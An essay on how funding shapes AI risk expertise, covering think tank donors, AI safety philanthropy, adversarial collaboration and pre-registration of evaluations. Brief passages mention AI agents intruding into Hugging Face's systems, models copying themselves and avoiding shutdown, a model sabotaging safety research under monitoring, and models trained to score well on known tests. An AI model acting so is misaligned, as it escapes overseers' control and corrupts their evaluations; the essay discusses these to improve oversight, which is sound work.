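A funder that wanted reassurance could back the four lowest estimates in the same way and bring the average down to 6 percent.

Disclosure doesn't correct this shift. If all 24 funded papers name the worried funder, the average is still 14 percent. A reader who discounts those papers as insincere is mistaken, because the researchers would have given the same figures without a grant. A reader who ignores them is left with six papers that average 6 percent, which is as far below the right answer as 14 percent is above it. Counting each researcher once would give the right answer in this example, but often wouldn't in a real field, because grants also determine who becomes a researcher.

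The effect of a second funder depends on its preferences. In this table, each funder pays for 20 extra papers.

| Funders | Average estimate | Share of papers by the two researchers who say 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 20% |
| One that prefers high estimates | 14% | 7% |
| Two that prefer high estimates | 14.8% | 4% |
| One that prefers high estimates and one that prefers low ones | 10% | 4% |
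| One that prefers high estimates and one that spreads its grants evenly, as a lottery would on average | 12.4% | 12% |

Two funders with the same preferences are slightly worse than one. Funders with opposed preferences return the average to its starting point, but they fill the literature with both extremes and leave almost no moderate researchers. The lottery corrects the average less but keeps more of the moderates.

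The effects of opposed funders also cancel out only if the funders are about equally rich. If the second funder could pay for only four extra papers, the average would fall from 14 percent to 12.8 percent.

The original average isn't necessarily right either. If the evidence strongly favours one side, a rich backer gives the other side more attention than it deserves. Weatherall and colleagues found something similar when they simulated journalists who always reported one result from each side of a scientific dispute. Policymakers who relied on those journalists still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than those who saw all the results. Having many funders can stop one payer from deciding which views survive, but it doesn't show which view is correct.

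Having many funders also can't stop a campaigner from quoting research selectively. In another of Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, a propagandist funded no research and only passed on genuine results that happened to favour the wrong theory. Policymakers could become almost certain of that theory while the scientists agreed on the right one. Policymakers were harder to mislead if they heard directly from more scientists, so a legislator who wants to benefit from a varied field has to hear from researchers beyond one campaign's witness list.

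### What many funders did for policy research

Think tanks are the closest precedent for AI risk expertise because they also sell judgement about questions that experiments can't settle. Many have a long list of donors, but the record suggests that the number of donors matters less than whether they want different things.

#### Nuclear weapons

In *No such thing as a free donation?*, the best study of this, Egeland and Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed people in the field. Effectively all 45 took money from companies that make nuclear weapons or governments that rely on them for deterrence, and the researchers concluded that this money had real effects on intellectual freedom.

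Pelopidas described three such effects in the Quincy Institute's panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). Pelopidas said that direct censorship was very rare and self-censorship was widespread. The third effect, "perspective filtering", is another name for industrial selection, in which think tanks hire analysts who already agree with their funders. Analysts hired this way believe what they write, so their sincerity is no defence of the funding. Pelopidas thinks the result is a debate about small adjustments to nuclear arsenals, although Russia and the United States dismantled about 80 percent of theirs between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s.

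The study provides weaker evidence of how much of this the money caused. Nearly every think tank takes such funding, so there is no independent group to compare them with, and analysts might favour small adjustments because they think large ones are dangerous. Pelopidas also has his own position on funding, since his research programme refuses money from both the nuclear industry and disarmament campaigners. Still, having more than one donor evidently did not solve the think tanks' problem, since so many donors had an interest in keeping nuclear weapons.

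#### What the trackers can show

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, runs a public database of donations to think tanks. Its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that 75 American foreign policy think tanks received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from military contractors in 2024. About 40 percent of the think tanks named no donors, so the true sums are probably higher.

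The institute suggests that this money may explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran in February 2026, but the database can't establish that. Three of the think tanks the institute criticises for promoting the war disclose nothing about their donors, so there is no record of whether contractors paid them. The largest foreign donors were Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Britain, which compete on some matters but are all American partners. A think tank could take money from all four and still hear much the same view of American power.

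Secrecy undermines the remedy of having many funders, as well as disclosure, because without donor lists nobody can tell whether a field's funders have opposing aims or all want the same thing. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 35 percent of North American think tanks in one survey disclosed their funding, compared with 67 percent in Asia.

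Funders can also copy each other. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the staff of the conservative Bradley Foundation, told the Quincy panel that foundations routinely ask applicants who else supports them. Staff were reassured when another foundation had already agreed to fund an applicant, though a funder's name could also be a warning. If enough foundations reason this way, grants from ten of them may reflect only one independent judgement.

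#### Google and New America

A 2017 dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, shows how hard it is to prove pressure from a large donor. The think tank had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation since 1999, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Academic Dismissed From Think Tank After Criticizing Megadonor Google*. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran New America's Open Markets programme, which studied monopolies, published a statement welcoming a European antitrust fine against Google. The think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, soon told him that the programme and New America should separate.

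Lynn blamed pressure from Google. His colleague Sarah Miller told Axios (*Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank*, 2017) that Schmidt had contacted Slaughter. Fortune (2017) reported that Slaughter wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of Lynn's work. New America told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that no funder had ever suggested withdrawing money over Open Markets.

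Both accounts could be partly true, because a think tank can protect a donor's goodwill without receiving a threat. In a separate email quoted by Common Dreams (2017), Slaughter told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". New America had other donors, but losing Google would still have hurt colleagues who had nothing to do with Lynn. Other funders were more useful outside New America, where Lynn's team set up the Open Markets Institute and kept criticising Google. That would have been much harder if Google had been the field's only funder.

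#### Core grants and project grants

The terms of a grant may matter as much as the number of donors. A core grant pays for an organisation's general work, while a project grant pays for a task the funder has approved. Estefanía Terán of On Think Tanks, a group that surveys the sector, told the Quincy panel that this difference affects independence more than who the donor is. Ten short project grants from ten donors can leave a think tank with no time to pursue its own questions.

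Core grants are scarce. Only 18 percent of think tanks rely mainly on them, and 70 percent operate on project grants that last two years or less, according to early results in On Think Tanks' *How four think tanks are adapting as core funding declines* (2026). Core grants also help less than think tanks hope. Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán (2025), in *State of the Sector Report 2025*, surveyed 333 think tanks and found that those with core funding had only slightly less trouble covering their overheads, a difference that could be due to chance. The think tanks chose whether to take part and reported on themselves, and the survey didn't test whether core funding changed what they published.

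Some think tanks restrict where their income comes from. CIPS, in Indonesia, requires at least half of its income to come from private philanthropy and caps the share from any single company or government. These rules suit an organisation worried mainly about corporate and state influence, but they would do little for an AI safety group, whose dominant donor is likely to be a philanthropy.

### Who funds AI safety

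Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The table compares these figures with those of other large donors. The other donors' figures are rough estimates from public statements, and some money may be counted twice because one funder can give through another.

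| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Financial link to AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its main donors invested early in Anthropic and later moved the stake to a nonprofit |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Varies with the donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Its main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round |
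| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Makes for-profit investments in the areas it funds |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, its co-founder, used to run Google |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns 26 percent of OpenAI |

On these figures, Coefficient provided about 70 percent of the money in 2025 and will provide somewhat under 60 percent in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on it, even as its budget triples. But Coefficient recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

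Coefficient also decides faster and with fewer people than before. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. There is a good argument for this if powerful AI is a few years away, but it means a small group decides much of what the field studies, based on its own view of which research matters. Coefficient has begun to recruit founders for organisations it thinks should exist, which goes further than choosing among applicants.

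Some of Coefficient's practices reduce the risk. It gives long grants, such as $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, so its grantees don't have to please it every few months. One of its teams plans for very rapid AI progress while others hedge across slower timelines. But all these teams answer to one organisation with the same main donors. A researcher it rejects can turn to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not for a grant of that size.

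#### Shared stakes and shared beliefs

Most of the funders in the table have some financial link to an AI company, and the pattern is old. In the early 2010s Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to study the risk of extinction from AI. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and that Thiel became the company's first investor.

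Whether these stakes cancel out depends on the question, as it does for a consultant to several AI companies. An evaluator funded by both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders has little reason to favour either company, but the two funders have the same interest when the question is whether to stop developing advanced AI.

The donors' financial interests are a poor guide to what they support, though. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, new liability laws and off-switches, several of which could reduce the value of an Anthropic stake. The donors' shared beliefs may influence which ideas and experts get funded more than their investments do. Campos and Schiff trace much of the field's vocabulary, including "alignment", to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". The early donors may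 have recognised good ideas before anyone else did, but this is hard to check in a field that developed on one group's money, because the people who would have developed rival ideas had less support.

#### Anthropic's new donors

Anthropic's stock market listing will probably bring in many more donors. If the founders gave AI safety 1 percent of their $112 billion pledge in one year, they would match everything Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026. Employees could also give.

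This remedy is to add more donors, but if most of them prefer researchers who think a careful company can manage the danger, they will act like the two like-minded funders in the worked example. The donor rules at METR and Transluce don't affect which views get funding across the field.

Coefficient's head start could narrow the choice further. Coefficient says it is building up organisations now partly so that they can use the expected wave of donations well. This is sensible, and new donors with little time will welcome a list of established groups. But they will then be choosing largely among groups Coefficient has already selected, much as the public agency in Holman and Bruner's model rewarded scientists whom the company had made productive. Donors who want to support a wider range of groups could reserve part of their money for competent applicants Coefficient has turned down, or let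 people outside their own circle distribute it.

#### Money on the other side

AI safety's opponents also have rich backers. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments that campaigns against strict AI regulation. Its spending counterbalances donations, such as Anthropic's, to candidates who favour safety rules. It does much less to balance expertise, because it funds campaigns and hardly any research.

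Industry could also fund researchers who sincerely doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. The tobacco industry backed Wilhelm Hueper, whose work on asbestos and lung cancer was correct. Weatherall and colleagues explain that evidence of another cause suited cigarette makers. An AI company could similarly support good work on bias or job losses to draw attention away from extinction, or do the reverse. Such research deserves a hearing on its merits. If it comes to dominate because one industry favors its subject, the remedy is to fund the subjects it leaves out, since the research itself is sound.

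#### What splitting the money costs

More funders mean more applications and reports, and small organisations already struggle with both. Splitting a budget can also weaken the research. Weatherall and colleagues recommend a few large studies over many small ones, because small studies more often produce false results that a propagandist can quote. Tests of frontier models are expensive, and ten modest grants may not produce one good evaluation. Several funders that can each pay for a serious project would be better than dozens that cannot. Pooling the money would solve the problem of scale, but a single committee would then choose what to fund, just as with a single funder.

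### Telling sway from selection

Having many funders mainly reduces bias from selection, so it matters how much of the bias in AI risk expertise comes from selection and how much from sway. Anthropic's employees are more confident in careful AI development than outside critics are, but this doesn't show which is responsible, since the company may have hired people who were already confident or made them confident after they joined.

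Comparing researchers' views before and after a grant could show whether funders choose people who already agree with them or change the views of those they fund. Suppose that researchers who won a grant put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent on average, while those who narrowly missed one put it at 10 percent. If the winners already said 15 percent before they applied, the funder selected people with that view. If both groups used to say 10 percent, the grant probably swayed the winners. The early estimates would need to be recorded well before the application, because applicants may adjust their views to suit the funder. Some estimates should also be anonymous, to detect people who change only what they say in public.

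A lottery would make the test much stronger. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting good proposals, so it could choose some winners at random from those near the cut-off and survey all the applicants in the lottery a year later. The funded and unfunded groups would be similar at the start, so selection would be unlikely to explain any later difference in their views. The lottery would also fund some people the grantmakers would have rejected, which is why random funding was useful in Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulations.

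Jobs are harder to study, because a new employee gets information as well as a salary. Someone who joins Anthropic and becomes less worried may have been reassured by owning shares or by seeing how the company works. METR's embedded evaluators offer a partial comparison, since they have employee-like access to Anthropic but own none of it. If new employees grew more confident over a year and METR's team did not, that would suggest the shares or the company's culture had influenced the employees. If both groups changed by the same amount, what they saw inside the company would be the more likely cause. The groups are small, and people who choose to work for an evaluator differ from those who choose to work for the company, so one such comparison would be suggestive at best. It would still be better evidence than anyone now has about which experts changed their views because of money and which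 already held those views when they were funded.

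## The case for adversarial collaboration and rules fixed in advance

Even if a grant lottery showed that funding changes researchers' views, it would not show whether the new views were wrong. An argument about AI risk is as good as its evidence and reasoning, whoever paid for it. Supporters of adversarial collaboration and pre-registration would therefore let Anthropic's staff, Coefficient Giving's grantees and AI sceptics all study AI risk, provided they commit to a method before they know the result and let others check that they followed it.

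In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree run a study together and agree on its rules in advance. Pre-registration needs only one team, which records its plan with a time stamp before collecting any data. Both limit the small choices through which conflicts of interest can bias a study, such as which outcome to report or which inconvenient data to drop.

Adversarial collaboration and rules fixed in advance also partly answer Thompson's point that most people affected by a decision can't judge the expert's work. Someone who couldn't design a drug trial can still compare a registered plan with the published report. And if a study's fiercest critic helped design it, a reader can assume it avoids the faults that critic would have spotted.

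### How an adversarial collaboration runs

The usual procedure for adversarial collaboration comes from *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). The two sides agree on a first experiment and choose a trusted colleague as arbiter. Each side tries to name results that would change its mind, at least a little, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these predictions so that nobody can misremember them.

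Mellers and colleagues advise both sides to accept in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, since people usually think of a better test after seeing a result they dislike. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. Everyone signs the same article, but the two sides can write separate conclusions, at a length agreed beforehand.

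The three presented the method as new, then published an *Erratum* when the psychologist Edwin Locke told them that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

### The Linda dispute

Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about the Linda problem, which Kahneman had devised with Amos Tversky. It describes Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

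Hertwig suspected that the wording misled people, because "and" can join two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In an earlier test in Munich, he had asked students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. Their average answers were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Different students judged each description, so none could notice a contradiction.

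Kahneman accepted that "who are" would remove the error, but thought it would do so by giving people a strong hint. Hertwig then proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted that this phrase would eliminate the error, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, ran three experiments with American students.

| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | Experiment 1: one unrelated item | Experiment 2: no unrelated items | Experiment 3: five unrelated items |
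| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, students also estimated the number of high school teachers, an unrelated item. The error appeared with all three phrases, including "who are", where both men had expected no error. Hertwig then had the unrelated item removed, and the error disappeared for both of his phrases but not for plain "and". For the last experiment, Kahneman added five unrelated items and asked students to rank all the items before estimating. The error returned with "and are".

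Neither man gave up his theory. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error and seemed to matter less when students had other items to compare. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's explanation, but that the second "came as a complete surprise". He suggested that students think more carefully about a description when they see it alone. He admitted that he had come up with this explanation afterwards, and proposed ways to test it.

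The order of the experiments matters more for funding bias than the puzzle does. Hertwig and Kahneman each designed an experiment whose result suited him, though both were honest and neither had money at stake. A reader who saw only one experiment would have been misled. Drug companies get the same advantage when they choose a weak comparison for their product. An adversarial collaboration removes that advantage by putting both designs in one paper.

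The results have held up only in part. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists one replication, from 2021. The replication found the conjunction error with Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but no error with James, a second character in the original study.

### The consciousness test

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when information about it is broadcast widely across the brain, and that the front of the brain is central to this process. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way parts of a system affect one another, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain.

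*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante et al., 2025) reports the result of an adversarial collaboration. Supporters of both theories joined a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, to register the design, the rival predictions and what each outcome would mean. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at clearly visible images for different lengths of time.

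Dehaene's theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The second burst was mostly missing, and the front of the brain carried little information about some features of the images. Tononi's theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Some of those areas stayed active throughout, but the researchers did not find lasting synchronisation.

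Both theories therefore failed an important test that their own supporters had accepted, and both still have defenders, including Dehaene and Tononi. The one public concession came in 2023, when the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who favours Tononi's theory, admitted losing a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that science would by then have found a clear sign of consciousness in the brain. Nautilus reports that the collaboration's results supported this concession. Koch was conceding that the question was still open, which is much easier than conceding that a favourite theory is wrong.

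Other researchers, who had not joined the agreement between the two camps and weren't bound by it, reacted more angrily. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in 2023, after the first results came out. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called Tononi's theory pseudoscience, although the experiment had gone badly for Dehaene's theory too.

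The test also took about seven years. According to the Cogitate Consortium, work began at a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, and the paper appeared in April 2025. Mellers and colleagues had recommended short deadlines because delay leads to discord.

Joint tests can also miss the central disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a different adversarial collaboration, explains that researchers need experiments on which every theory makes a prediction. If the theories are very different, the only such experiments may concern side issues. If a theory fails one of these experiments, its supporters can keep it by changing a minor assumption.

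### Whether adversaries change their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About a third said beliefs had changed, about a quarter said they hadn't, and most of the rest gave a more complicated answer. As one put it, people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better.

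This is probably too optimistic. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock and Clark also promote the method.

Adversarial collaboration can work even on questions where people hold strong political views. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about who resists evidence most: conservatives, people at both political extremes, or nobody in particular. They ran two pre-registered studies with 6,181 Americans and concluded that the answer depends on the question. Each camp could presumably have published a study that supported its own view, so the joint answer is more useful even though it favors no camp.

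### A collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

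The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks the two groups debated on a private forum, and members of opposing groups met by video every two weeks to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran most of the calls. The institute paid participants by the hour.

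| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates, after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
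| Median chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups hardly converged, and the debate doesn't fully explain even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other would. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned knew least about AI safety ideas. Field suggests teaching those ideas more clearly. But the sceptics in the institute's study spent a median of 80 hours on the project and still put the risk near 0.1 percent. People who already find the risk plausible may be more likely to read about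 it, which could explain Field's finding. Only about 10 percent of those Field contacted replied, so the survey may not describe AI experts in general.

#### The search for a decisive question

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made forecasts on the best of them. A good crux has to be reasonably likely and also make a large difference. The arithmetic works like this for a concerned participant who starts at 25 percent and gives the event a one-in-five chance:

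25% = (20% × 6.2%) + (80% × 29.7%)

The estimate falls to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. For the participant to be consistent, the average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the starting estimate.

The same rule limits how much sceptics can expect to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think they have more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 percent.

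One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance of happening and would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 percent, if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Some popular topics made no difference to the median member of either group, including faster American economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI models before release.

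Most of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also had different worldviews. Sceptics expected change to be slow, as it usually is, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues did not work out how much of the gap each difference explained.

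For each group, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would respond most to superforecasters, and the concerned group to leading alignment researchers. Relying on trusted colleagues is reasonable, but it gives funders more influence. If a philanthropy chooses which alignment researchers have careers, it also influences the people who rely on those researchers' judgement.

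### What has happened since 2023

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, and the institute does not appear to have published scores for them. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems was the sort of real event that sceptics had asked for, but it may not settle the question about METR, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things in the wild.

The institute has more results from a larger forecasting tournament it ran in 2022, from which it recruited the sceptics. The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate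 overall. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 2 percent. The scores so far give little reason to prefer either estimate.

Superforecasters and experts have both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In a separate study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test before 2030, but models had already done so by early 2025.

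These misses weaken the sceptics' argument that AI will not become dangerous enough to cause extinction by 2100. They weaken the sceptics' other arguments less, because both groups in the 2023 collaboration already expected powerful AI this century, and faster progress does not show that AI would try to kill everyone or would succeed.

The institute's newer project is a survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three rounds, which began in June 2025. The panel's 339 experts answer new questions roughly every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The survey reaches far more people than the 2023 project but requires much less of each participant, since each survey takes a median of 44 minutes and nobody has to debate an opponent.

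The panel's main contribution is to ask the same people again. In 2026 it repeated its first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040, so readers can track changes of opinion without relying on anyone's memory. It also asked when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These medians are only three years apart, but the 2023 groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming and still gave very different chances of catastrophe.

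The panel also shows how much depends on who writes the questions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that panellists had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, when even the "slow" option described something close to human-level AI. Panellists were also predicting which option other panellists would later choose, which differs from estimating how likely each option is. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out this confusion, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The critics could find the mistake because the institute had published the exact wording of the question.

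### Trial registration in medicine

Medicine has the most experience with rules fixed in advance. A 1997 American law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers state before a trial its primary outcome, the result they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Without such a statement, researchers who measure ten things can present whichever one improved as the point of the study.

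Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared large heart trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, with later ones, all of which had. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, funded all 55 trials, and each tested a drug or dietary supplement.

| Primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
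| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives | Unlikely: 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo |
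| Companies were less involved | Unlikely: 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or donated drugs |
| Journals became readier to publish disappointing results | Unlikely: nearly all trials of this size reach publication anyway |
| Researchers had fewer promising drugs to test | Unlikely: earlier studies had supported nearly all the treatments |
| Ordinary care improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add | Possible |
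| The institute took a larger part in designing and running trials | Possible: it was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones |

The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials' other measurements. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had still been free to choose their main result afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported success, close to the 57 percent before 2000.

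Kaplan and Irvin caution that their comparison can't prove registration caused the change, because it covers few trials and nobody assigned registration at random. It is still encouraging for anyone who thinks research methods matter more than financial interests. Registration kept researchers from choosing a flattering outcome after seeing the data. Every later paper with a disclosure section had at least one author who had consulted for industry, yet only two of the 25 trials found a benefit.

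Registration also addresses the selective publication that Oostrom found in drug trials. A public record of every trial lets outsiders notice when results go unpublished, but a company doesn't have to publish them unless a law or contract requires it.

### Registering AI evaluations

AI evaluation has no equivalent rule, but *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary protocol with six phases. Evaluators first set their goals, then choose and justify their tests and method of analysis, and then write a project plan. At the end of this third phase, they submit the plan to a time-stamped repository, before they collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. Finally, they write a report that explains every departure from the plan.

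Evaluators may still change their plans. Pilot tests often reveal a broken question or an unexpected behaviour, and forbidding changes would make evaluations worse. Carro and colleagues ask only that evaluators document the change, so that readers can judge whether the reason was good. They try the protocol on six cases, including a search for prompts that make the language model GPT-3 state falsehoods and a choice between two face recognition systems.

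A plan written in advance would have helped in several recent disputes. It would have specified which version of o3 OpenAI and Epoch AI were each testing on FrontierMath, and under what conditions. METR could have used one to commit to a method for processing GPT-5.6 Sol's results. A time-stamped plan for Apollo's work at OpenAI would have shown which side was right about how much of the model's training the assignment covered.

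Registration would probably constrain AI companies less than it constrains drug companies. A heart trial takes years and costs millions, so nobody can run it in secret first to see how it turns out. A company can test its own model overnight, drop the tests that go badly and register the rest. To prevent this, someone else would have to choose the tests, or the company would have to log every run.

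Publishing a plan early can also spoil a test, because a company that knows what evaluators will measure can train its model to score well. The repository could keep the plan sealed until the evaluation is over, and the time stamp would still prove that the evaluators had not changed it.

### Where the method falls short for AI risk

A fixed method is most useful when the result arrives soon enough to show who was wrong. Kahneman and Hertwig could run another experiment within months, and researchers running a heart trial can eventually count the deaths. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be tested in time to help. The 2023 collaboration tried to get around this with cruxes, but it would take about 19 as good as the METR question to close the gap between the two sides, even if their effects simply added up, which they probably wouldn't because many of the questions overlap.

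Adversarial collaboration works better on narrower claims. Suppose Anthropic says that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to sabotage safety research. Its staff and an outside critic could agree on a set of sabotage attempts, the catch rate that would count as failure, and an arbiter to hold the data. If companies embed several evaluators with different views, some of them could act as the critic. The company could still refuse to give the critic access, even if both sides agreed on the method.

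The choice of participants can also exaggerate a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited sceptics who put the risk of extinction below 1 percent and concerned people it expected to put it above 10 percent. That made sense for studying disagreement, but it left out people with estimates in between. Many experts probably belong to that group, since half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of a similar outcome at 5 percent or more. A legislator who saw only the 2023 result might think the field consists of two hostile camps.

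The organisers of a collaboration have funders too. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and suggested reading for the sceptics, including essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who also commented on the report. If the funder hoped that the sceptics would become more worried, they hardly did, which is some evidence that the design was fair. Rosenberg and colleagues also reported plainly that the groups had barely converged.

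Fair rules offer less protection against a funder's choice of subject. Participants could propose their own cruxes, but the organisers had already chosen existential catastrophe by 2100 as the main question. People who worry more about surveillance, lost jobs or the power of AI companies had little reason to take part. Holman and Bruner's model shows how funding honest scientists can mislead a field, and funding honest collaborations on a single question could do the same. Organisers could reduce this risk by letting each side choose half of the main questions, or by asking people outside both camps which disputes they most need settled.

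## What independence costs in expertise and access

Adversarial collaboration lets people with a stake in the outcome take part in research while an opponent watches them. Excluding them means losing what only they know, which in AI may be a great deal. An Anthropic employee can work with unreleased models every day, while an expert with no ties to any company sees only what the companies publish.

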